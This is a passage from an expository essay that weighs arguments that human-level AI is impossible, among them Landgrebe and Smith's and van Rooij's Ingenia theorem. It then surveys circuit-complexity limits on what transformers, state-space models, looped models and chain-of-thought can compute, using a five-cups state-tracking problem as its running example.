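Rapaport says little about ergodicity and concentrates on this claim. He distinguishes simulating a system from emulating it. One sorting program simulates another if it sorts the same lists into the same order by any method, but emulates it only if it also follows the same steps. According to the book, engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport answers that a machine needs only to perform within the range of human ability, by whatever method. He compares the book's argument to saying that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

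He adds that an imperfect model may be good enough. Human drivers make mistakes, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and an agent that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A useful model also does not need to predict exactly what will happen. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* gives a theoretical account in which learned models handle complex systems with probabilities.

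The book's answer is that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from reality. Such errors do ruin long-range weather forecasts, but an intelligent machine doesn't have to match one particular course of events. Rapaport comes close to making this reply when he points out that there is no "generic brain" to emulate. Two people who give a stranger directions will use different words and perhaps choose different routes, and both can be right. A machine's directions can differ from both of theirs without being wrong.

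The good regulator theorem, a result in control theory, shows that the simplest of the best possible controllers must mirror the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the theorem covers only optimal control. It therefore doesn't show that a machine whose control is merely good enough has to model its surroundings.

Rapaport's most damaging objection is to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean it in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. But that result has a proof, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve the problem. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, which shows at most that no known mathematics can model complex systems fully. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue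 that none ever will. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, though their descendants invented it. Landgrebe and Smith don't supply a proof in the 2026 essay either, and write only that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required.

### Two arguments that a machine could do it in principle

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments that general intelligence can be built or learned. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. The theorem covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, which compute g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). Such a network multiplies its inputs x by weights A, adds constants b, applies a fixed function σ to each result, and combines the results using weights C. Suppose σ is not a polynomial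 and f is a continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs. Then for any tolerance ε > 0, a large enough network with suitable weights keeps g(x) within ε of f(x) for every x in the range. The argument concludes that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith point to three restrictions:

- The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. This is the gap between expressivity and learnability, and they are right to insist on it. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the hidden layer either, so the network might have to be as impractically large as Block's table of conversations.
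- It covers only a closed and bounded range of inputs, whereas the real world is open and shifting. This matters less than it seems to, because any actual machine receives inputs of limited length and precision, however varied the world that produces them.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that intelligence is one. A person may respond to the same remark differently on different days. But if the input includes the earlier conversation and the relevant news, one fixed function can give a different response each time.

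The other argument comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis. Ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that such a computer could simulate it.

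Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This objection is weak because a person isn't a complete model of the environment either. A simulated person who received and reacted to new information would be as intelligent as the original.

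Their best reply is that even if the principle is true, a programmer simulating a brain would need equations that describe it and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Nobody can measure all that. But they also say they don't claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. Their claim is therefore that nobody can obtain the program, which differs from Penrose's claim that the brain does something no program could do.

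But there are other ways to obtain an intelligent system than measuring a brain particle by particle. Evolution and training don't require anyone to write down equations for the result. Landgrebe and Smith reject training because they think the data can never be adequate, so this part of their argument depends on the doubtful inference from non-ergodicity to inadequate training data.

A proof that general intelligence is possible in principle leaves most practical questions open. Even if a generally intelligent program exists, engineers may never find it, or it may run too slowly to be useful. Its existence also would not show that a transformer could run it efficiently or learn it from text.

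### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to produce human-like behaviour. They give her much better conditions than any real engineer has: error-free data, as many samples as she likes, and any learning method, including those not yet invented. They also grant that an algorithm for human behaviour exists. Landgrebe and Smith would object to the assumption about data, since they deny that anyone can sample human intelligence adequately.

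Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The mathematics encodes each situation as a string of n binary digits, so a larger n allows more complex situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set that would be human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

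The program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. The margin over chance, ε(n), may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt, provided that her probability of doing so doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex.

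Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is that this problem is intractable. A problem is intractable if no tractable method solves it in all cases. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps soon becomes useless as n grows. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. The theorem relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that no tractable method exists for a large family of problems called NP-hard.

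The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single binary digit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. To see why this can be hard, suppose that y is one digit of the output of a good cipher applied to x. A short program that contains the secret key will predict every y, but the ys look random to anyone without the key. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

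Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve this one:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it, and let M learn from the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the learning and testing many times, and keep the best program.
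4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly beat chance in at least one of the runs, and if none exists, it cannot beat chance in any of them. The four steps would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast way to solve that problem exists, M cannot exist.

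Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They say such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be wrong rarely. For example, 100 binary digits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a system that failed in only one in a billion would still fail in about 10²¹ of them.

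Their stronger conclusion, that AI systems do not meet even the theorem's very low standard, is hard to believe. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot's replies are often things a person would say, which is almost never true of random strings of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems seem human-like only in tests that aren't rigorous enough. Harder tests may well reveal large differences between chatbots and people, but it is difficult to see how they could show that a chatbot does no better than random letters.

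### What the theorem assumes about the data

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learning problem with samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows samples from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cipher's output. The second step above therefore goes wrong, because a method that fails to learn a cipher's output might still learn human behaviour well.

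Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, it would also show that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics does not refer to people, so "human-like behaviour" could be replaced with "correct label" throughout. Neural networks have labelled these photographs successfully since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivially easy.

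The Ingenia theorem does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about logical formulas. No known method can quickly determine, for every formula, whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. But the problem is easy if every clause contains only two terms. A claim that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore has to rest on facts about human behaviour, just as a claim that a particular formula is hard has to rest on an examination of that formula.

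This also undermines the claim of van Rooij and colleagues that, because they gave Dr Ingenia such favourable conditions, the real problem can only be harder than hers. They made her problem easier in several ways, but requiring her method to work on any data made it harder.

Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer be able to generate the samples efficiently, so the data cannot be completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that they treat this restriction as significant, and it is the closest they come to a reply. He answers that it still allows strings that nobody would ever say or write. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves.

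A better defence would be that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, so human behaviour contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is limited. If they write the steps down, the data can include those steps, which may make the algorithm much easier to learn. Leaving out the steps or the secret key would make some of the behaviour unlearnable, but this would be uninteresting because a person without the key couldn't predict the output either.

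Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, state that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. On problems with some structure, a method with a suitable bias does better than the rest. Children have a suitable bias for learning human behaviour, since they learn much of it from the people around them. They begin with a human brain, and finding an equally good starting point for a machine may be the hard part, as van Rooij and colleagues could answer, but their theorem doesn't show that it is.

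In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) makes a broader argument from the origin of people. If producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or the assumption about NP-hard problems is false. This argument is weaker than his criticism of the proof, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and one success after billions of years of evolution is little evidence about that growth. Evolution also didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that anyone could build a human-like system from such examples in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that anyone can.

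## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

The arguments so far were about every program or every learning method, and none of them established a limit on what machines can do. Researchers have proved limits for transformers, but only for a single pass through the layers. In one pass, an 80-layer model does 80 rounds of work, and each round can involve every token of the input at the same time. The model can therefore do a huge number of operations in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence.

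For many tasks this doesn't matter. A hundred clerks can check a hundred invoices as quickly as one clerk can check one. But they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next, because nobody can look for the fifth clue until someone has read the fourth.

### Circuits of limited depth

Computer scientists make this difference exact with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate computes one binary digit from the digits it receives. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate has a single input and changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth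 roughly measures how long the circuit takes to run.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n, and a simple procedure that generates them. Four classes of problems matter here. In the first three, circuit size may grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.
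- TC0 also allows majority gates.
- NC1 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.
- P contains every problem that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Each class contains the ones before it. AC0 is smaller than TC0, because no family of AC0 circuits computes majority for every input length n. Nobody has proved that any two of TC0, NC1 and P differ.

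A circuit of majority gates with a fixed depth can track a ball hidden under one of two cups, however many signals it has to process. Each of n signals is 1 if the dealer swaps the cups and 0 if he leaves them alone, so the ball ends up under the other cup if the number of 1s is odd. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether there were at least k swaps, for any chosen k. One level of such gates can run this test for every k at once. The number of swaps is odd if, for some odd k, there were at least k swaps but not at least k + 1, and a few more levels can check that. A circuit for a thousand signals needs many more gates than one for ten, but the same number of levels.

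TC0 also contains multiplication. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that it even contains the problem of multiplying n whole numbers of n binary digits each. So the limits on a single pass don't rule out a transformer that works out 347 × 268 internally.

### Replacing each layer with a circuit

How much a transformer can compute in one pass depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each internal number. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives two main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought. They can solve only problems in AC0 if their precision stays constant as the input gets longer, and only problems in TC0 if it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

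The logarithm matters because it takes 10 bits to number 1,024 positions and 20 bits to number about a million. A model with 8-bit numbers has only 256 values for each, so it can't store an exact count up to 1,000 in one of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the logarithmic result in the form that allows comparison with ordinary classes such as P. Their proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, roughly as follows:

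1. Write each internal number as a string of bits. At each position, the embedding step that turns a token into numbers becomes a small circuit.
2. In an attention layer, every position computes a weighted average over the others. This means adding up n numbers, which majority gates can do in fixed depth.
3. The other step in each layer transforms each position separately. Each number has only about log n bits, so a table of all the possible cases for a basic operation has a size that is a fixed power of n, and a shallow circuit can store it.
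4. Stack the circuits in the order of the layers. If the circuit for one layer has depth k and the model has L layers, the total depth is about k × L, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives such a circuit for each component, including the one that produces the output. With constant precision, the averages in the second step are so coarse that the circuit doesn't need majority gates, so those transformers are in AC0.

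Real models store numbers in a fixed format, usually 16 or 32 bits, so strictly speaking the AC0 result applies to them. The TC0 result allows higher precision, so a model with fixed precision can't compute anything outside TC0 either. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that both results are essentially tight, because transformers whose internal lists of numbers can lengthen with the input can solve everything in AC0 at fixed precision and everything in TC0 at the higher precision.

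At fixed precision, what a transformer can compute depends heavily on the details of its design. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original two-part transformer design with ordinary floating-point numbers and no information about token positions. These models can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of the letter a, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. Nearly all current language models are decoder-only and receive information about position, so this exact result doesn't carry over to them.

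### Five cups

State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation while a sequence of steps changes it. To track a ball hidden under one of two cups, counting the swaps is enough, but with five cups the order of the shuffles matters. Suppose shuffle A moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 3 to 2, while shuffle B moves the cup in position 3 to position 4, the cup in 4 to 5, and the cup in 5 to 3. A ball that starts in position 1 ends up in position 4 if A comes first and in position 3 if B comes first.

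Following the ball through all n shuffles takes n steps in a row. It is quicker to combine neighbouring shuffles. A followed by B is a single shuffle, which moves the five cups to positions 4, 1, 2, 5 and 3. There are only 120 shuffles of five cups, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the result of combining any two. In the first round, 64 shuffles become 32, and all 32 combinations can happen at once. The next rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes 6 rounds for 64 shuffles, 10 for 1,024, and about log₂ n for n. Each round needs only a small circuit of fixed depth, so the problem is in NC1.

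In 1989 David Barrington proved that the five-cups problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a five-cups problem. If TC0 circuits could track five cups for every n, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five cups in a single pass for every n. With four cups or fewer, the problem breaks down into a few counting problems that majority gates can solve.

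The same structure appears in more ordinary tasks. Merrill and colleagues proved that following the pieces in a chess game is also NC1-complete if the notation gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. The difficulty depends on the notation, and standard chess notation, which names the piece, may make the task easier. They also show how the same problem can arise in a program that swaps the values of variables or a story in which people trade coins. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffles as a model for state tracking in general because other state-tracking tasks can be converted into them.

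The pairing method does not prove that log₂ n rounds are necessary. They would be necessary if each step could combine only two shuffles, but an attention layer can draw on all n at once. Some other method might use this to finish in a fixed number of rounds. Most experts think no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

### Depth and length

A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of pairing rounds, so it can track the cups up to some number of shuffles. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how to build a transformer that handles n shuffles with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 45 are enough for 1,024. A transformer built this way with 80 layers, as many as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has, could handle up to 262,144 shuffles.

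Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers of different depths on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, using the 60 shuffles of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps. They recorded the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate, and kept the best run at each depth. The results fit the line

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

so doubling the number of shuffles takes about five more layers. On this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. Making a model wider, by lengthening the lists of numbers inside it, helped far less. For 6-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

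This explains how a trained model can appear to have learned a general method when it hasn't. According to the fitted line, a 12-layer model can track about 55 shuffles. Someone who tested it on sequences of up to 50 would find few errors and might well conclude that it could track cups in general, but it would fail on sequences of 500. A model deep enough to track 500 shuffles would still fail on longer sequences.

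Earlier experiments by Merrill and colleagues are a reason not to treat every failure on long sequences as confirmation of the theorem. They trained models on three sets of 60 operations each. The first was the same set of five-object shuffles, and the second was addition on a clock with 60 hours, where order doesn't matter. In the third, order matters but the problem is still in TC0. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on the first and third sets. The TC0 limit can't explain the result on the third. Merrill and colleagues suggest that either transformers can't express all of TC0, or they can express the solution but training has difficulty finding it.

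Tests with video are even harder to interpret. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is also NC1-complete. They then tested leading models on videos in which three cups or cards were swapped five times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the right cup or card 34% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. The theorem can't explain this result, because tracking three objects is in TC0 and the videos had only five swaps. Most of the models did badly after a single swap, and those that wrote out the swaps often named the wrong cups, so misreading the movements was much of the problem. A model that Liu and Lee trained to write down the objects' paths scored over 90%.

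### What the theorems don't settle

The five-cups result depends on the unproven claim that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they are equal, a fixed-depth transformer for five cups might exist. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that transformers could provide evidence about this. If a transformer learned such a problem and then worked perfectly on much harder cases than those it was trained on, that would suggest the problem is in TC0. No such experiment could settle the question, because it can test only finitely many lengths.

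Even if the classes differ, the theorem is about all sequence lengths together, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. It also doesn't rule out a transformer that is correct on every sequence of 1,000 shuffles, such as the 45-layer construction. And because it concerns exact answers to every possible input, it doesn't establish how often a model will be right on the inputs people actually give it.

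The theorems also concern what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, not what it can learn through training. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, trained small transformers on 125 state-tracking tasks with inputs of at most 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 500. They could predict which tasks the models would handle at greater lengths by checking whether each task can be written in C-RASP, a simple programming language built around counting. Models trained on tasks that can be written in C-RASP stayed nearly perfect, while the others soon lost accuracy beyond 50 symbols.

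The game with two cups is not in C-RASP, even though a shallow circuit with majority gates solves it. On this evidence, a transformer trained on short versions of the game will probably fail on long ones. Yang and colleagues removed the usual information about token positions from their models, so commercial models might behave somewhat differently. The choice of training examples can also matter. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a task that transformers learn to solve by a general algorithm only with the right data.

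Ordinary code doesn't have this limit. A few lines can track five cups through any number of shuffles by repeating one step for each shuffle. A transformer with a chain of thought doesn't have it either, because it gets another pass with each token it generates.

### Designs with more serial steps

Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read their input one token at a time and update an internal state after each one. They take n steps in a row for n tokens, as the five-cups problem requires. Merrill and colleagues found that a single-layer RNN learned the task at every length they tried. But RNNs are slow to train, because the computer can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it.

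Merrill and Sabharwal suspected in 2022 that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. State-space models, which were meant to combine the advantages of both designs, are a good example. They update their state by the rule

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the current token's list of numbers, hᵢ is the new state, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices, or grids of numbers. This looks like an RNN. But in S4, an early model of this type, A is the same for every token, and in its successor Mamba it is diagonal, which means that it can only rescale each number in the state separately. Both restrictions allow a shallow circuit to jump straight to the final state, so Merrill and colleagues could prove that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC0.

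Merrill and colleagues also found a simple fix: let each token determine the whole matrix. If the state is five numbers that mark where the ball is, each shuffle is a matrix that rearranges those numbers, and multiplying the matrices combines the shuffles. A computer can still multiply them in pairs, so training remains fairly parallel. With this change, one layer was enough to learn the five-object task. They left open whether it would work in a large language model.

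Models with richer updates of this kind have since become common, usually mixed with attention layers. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) cites recent models from the Kimi and Qwen teams as examples. It shows that one type of linear update is complete for NC1, and so can track five cups. Nonlinear updates can do more, if standard conjectures are true, but they need extra parallel running time that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

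Some attention layers are also worth keeping, because an RNN has to fit everything it has read into a state of limited size. It therefore can't check whether the second half of a long text repeats the first, which is easy with attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a model with both types of layer can solve problems that neither type can solve alone, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. One such problem is to track changing pointers and then look up what they point to.

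A looped transformer gets its extra steps by running the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then runs nine more layers. That makes 57 layers for 64 shuffles and 89 for 1,024, more than in their other construction, but the weights are the same for every length. A similar model can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network. It starts with direct links and doubles the maximum route length it checks in each loop, so ten loops cover any network of 1,024 points. This model needs n³ blank tokens, or a million for a network of 100 points, so it is mainly a proof of what is possible.

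*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a separate reason to think that a fixed number of rounds is not enough for this problem. Specialists in parallel computing have looked for a faster method for sparse networks and conjecture that every method needs about log n rounds. Even a model that loops log n times can't compute the output of every circuit from a description of its gates and inputs, unless every problem in P can be solved very quickly in parallel, which most experts doubt.

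Trained looped models have had some success. *RecurTrace* (2026) cites work by Saunshi and colleagues from 2025, in which a block of layers run repeatedly rivalled a network with a separate layer for every step. *RecurTrace* adds a loop to an existing model, along with a component that predicts whether another loop would help, so that harder inputs get more computation. But according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the internal states of looped models often settle into a fixed cycle, after which each loop goes through the same states again. This makes a model's behaviour predictable when it runs for more loops than in training, but the repeated loops don't advance the calculation.

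Training a looped model to carry out the right steps may also be hard. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that loops can in principle replace much of a written chain of thought, with one token standing for many hidden steps. Ordinary training checks only the tokens, so it doesn't directly correct mistakes in the hidden steps. *PAR* (2026) tries to match each loop to a stage of the task, so that researchers can read an intermediate answer after every loop. It has done this only for artificial reasoning tasks, where the correct intermediate answers are easy to generate.

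## What written steps and memory add

An ordinary transformer also repeats its layers, because it runs once for every token it writes. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens applies 80,000 layers one after another. The result of each pass reaches the next pass only as a token, so the model has to write down whatever later passes depend on.

This is enough to track a ball under five cups. The model writes the ball's position after each shuffle. If shuffle A moves the ball from position 1 to 3 and shuffle B then moves it from 3 to 4, the model writes 3 and then 4. Each token depends only on the previous token and one shuffle from the input, so a model with few layers could follow any number of shuffles, as long as it can find the next one in the list.

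### From a few written tokens to an unlimited number

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect also depend on precision and on the type of attention. Commercial models use softmax attention, which gives every visible position some weight and puts most of it on the positions with the highest scores. Many proofs assume averaging hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the top-scoring positions and ignores the rest. For transformers with a fixed number of layers, the main results are:

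| Tokens written | Attention | Precision | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax | Fixed | Only problems in AC0 |
| About log n | Softmax | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Averaging hard | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Only problems that take a Turing machine about n² steps or fewer |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Averaging hard | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Exactly the problems in P |
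| Unlimited | Averaging hard | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Everything a Turing machine can |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds very little, because AC0 and TC0 already contain everything a transformer can do in a single pass at those precisions, and there are so few texts that short. If the input has 1,024 symbols and the model chooses between two tokens, there are only 1,024 possible texts of ten tokens. A circuit can contain copies of the transformer for every one of these texts, check all the texts at the same time to find the one the model would write, and use the answer that follows it.

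If the number of written steps is a fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Each pass takes a polynomial number of operations and there are polynomially many passes, so it can't solve anything outside P. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it can simulate a Turing machine as it writes, so it can solve every problem in P. P includes the five-cups problem. It also includes working out the output of any circuit from a description of its gates, which even a looped model with log n loops probably can't do.

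Hard attention is an idealisation, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax attention can imitate most versions of it, for example with suitable information about token positions. The last result in the table (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does not need hard attention.

### Running a Turing machine by looking back

A Turing machine changes the symbols on its tape, whereas a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text. The simulation gets around this by never storing the tape. For each step of the machine, the model records the new state, the symbol the machine printed and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the square that the machine is now scanning, the model uses these records:

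1. It adds up all the past movements, which gives the position of the head (the part of the machine that scans the tape).
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine printed at that step. If there was no such step, it reads the original input.

The latest record contains the current state. The state and the symbol together determine what the machine does next, according to a small table of rules stored in the model's weights.

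Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. Squares 1 to 3 of its tape hold 011, which is binary for 3, and the head starts on square 3 in a state called "carry". In this state the machine changes a 1 to 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0, it changes it to 1, moves right and enters a state called "return". In that state it moves right over any 0s, leaving them as they are, and stops at the first blank square. The first five steps look like this:

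| Step | Head position | Last earlier visit | Symbol read | Record written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None | 1, from the input | carry, 0, left |
| 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | None | 1, from the input | carry, 0, left |
| 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | None | 0, from the input | return, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 | Step 2 | 0, from step 2 | return, 0, right |
| 5 | 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Step 1 | 0, from step 1 | return, 0, right |

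At step 4 the input text still has a 1 for square 2, so a model that read the symbol from that text would get the wrong one. At step 6 the head is on square 4, which is blank because it had no input and the head has not visited it before. The machine stops there, with 100 on its tape, which is binary for 4.

Attention computes averages, so if it gives all past movements equal weight, the result is their sum divided by the number of steps. The same square would then have a different number at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a device called the layer-norm hash, which Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, also use. It represents position v by four numbers:

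φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2).

Dividing both v and 1 by the number of steps leaves φ(v) unchanged, so every visit to a square produces the same four numbers. Attention compares two positions by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results, which gives 1 if the positions are the same and less than 1 otherwise.

The difference can be tiny. Squares 2 and 3 score about 0.990, but squares 100 and 101 score about 0.999999995, which rounds to 1 in standard 32-bit precision. Longer runs therefore need higher precision, at least with this encoding.

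### How many tokens a computation needs

Simulating a Turing machine is a slow way to run an ordinary program. A computer can fetch any item from memory in one step, while a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach the item. A program that takes t steps on a computer can therefore take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and the model has to write a token for each of those steps.

Li and colleagues avoid this by simulating the computer directly. The model writes down each change to memory as an address and a value, and looks up an address by finding its latest record. Each instruction takes about w² tokens, where w is the number of binary digits in a memory cell, or about w tokens if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Ignoring constant factors, a program of a million steps with 20-digit cells takes 400 million tokens, or 20 million without multiplication and division, compared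 with a trillion through a Turing machine.

All three constructions differ slightly from a standard transformer. In the first, the model's internal lists of numbers get slowly longer as the input grows. The second passes lists of numbers from step to step instead of tokens, and the third adds a recurrent layer.

There are also lower bounds on how much a model must write. Li and colleagues point out that, with a fixed set of tokens, writing a w-digit number takes a number of tokens proportional to w. A model that writes out a new value at each of a program's t steps therefore needs about t × w tokens. This bound is for a particular program, and a different program might solve the same problem with fewer tokens.

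Other bounds hold whatever method the model uses. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a logarithmic number of tokens isn't enough to solve the five-cups problem. Some problems also provably take a Turing machine far more than n² steps, so the result for about n tokens implies that their chain of thought must grow faster than the length of the input.

Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who in 2025 proved lower bounds on the number of written tokens that several common problems require under hard attention, where each attention head can look at only one position. Under that restriction, even the game with two cups takes a number of written tokens proportional to the number of swaps. The bound depends heavily on the type of attention, since a model that averages over all positions can in principle count the swaps in a single pass.

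### One model for inputs of any length

Most of these results let precision grow with the length of the text, but an actual model's precision is fixed. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, however long its chain of thought. In a sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1, every extra term changes the answer. But in a long enough text, the numbers that encode token positions repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model must eventually give the same answer to two sums of different lengths.

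Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem, because softmax attention spreads its weight over more and more tokens. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token of an n-token text, other than the last, changes the scores for the next token by at most

C(ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. In a very long text, a single changed digit therefore makes almost no difference to the scores, although it may change the correct answer. If the model has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it will eventually fail.

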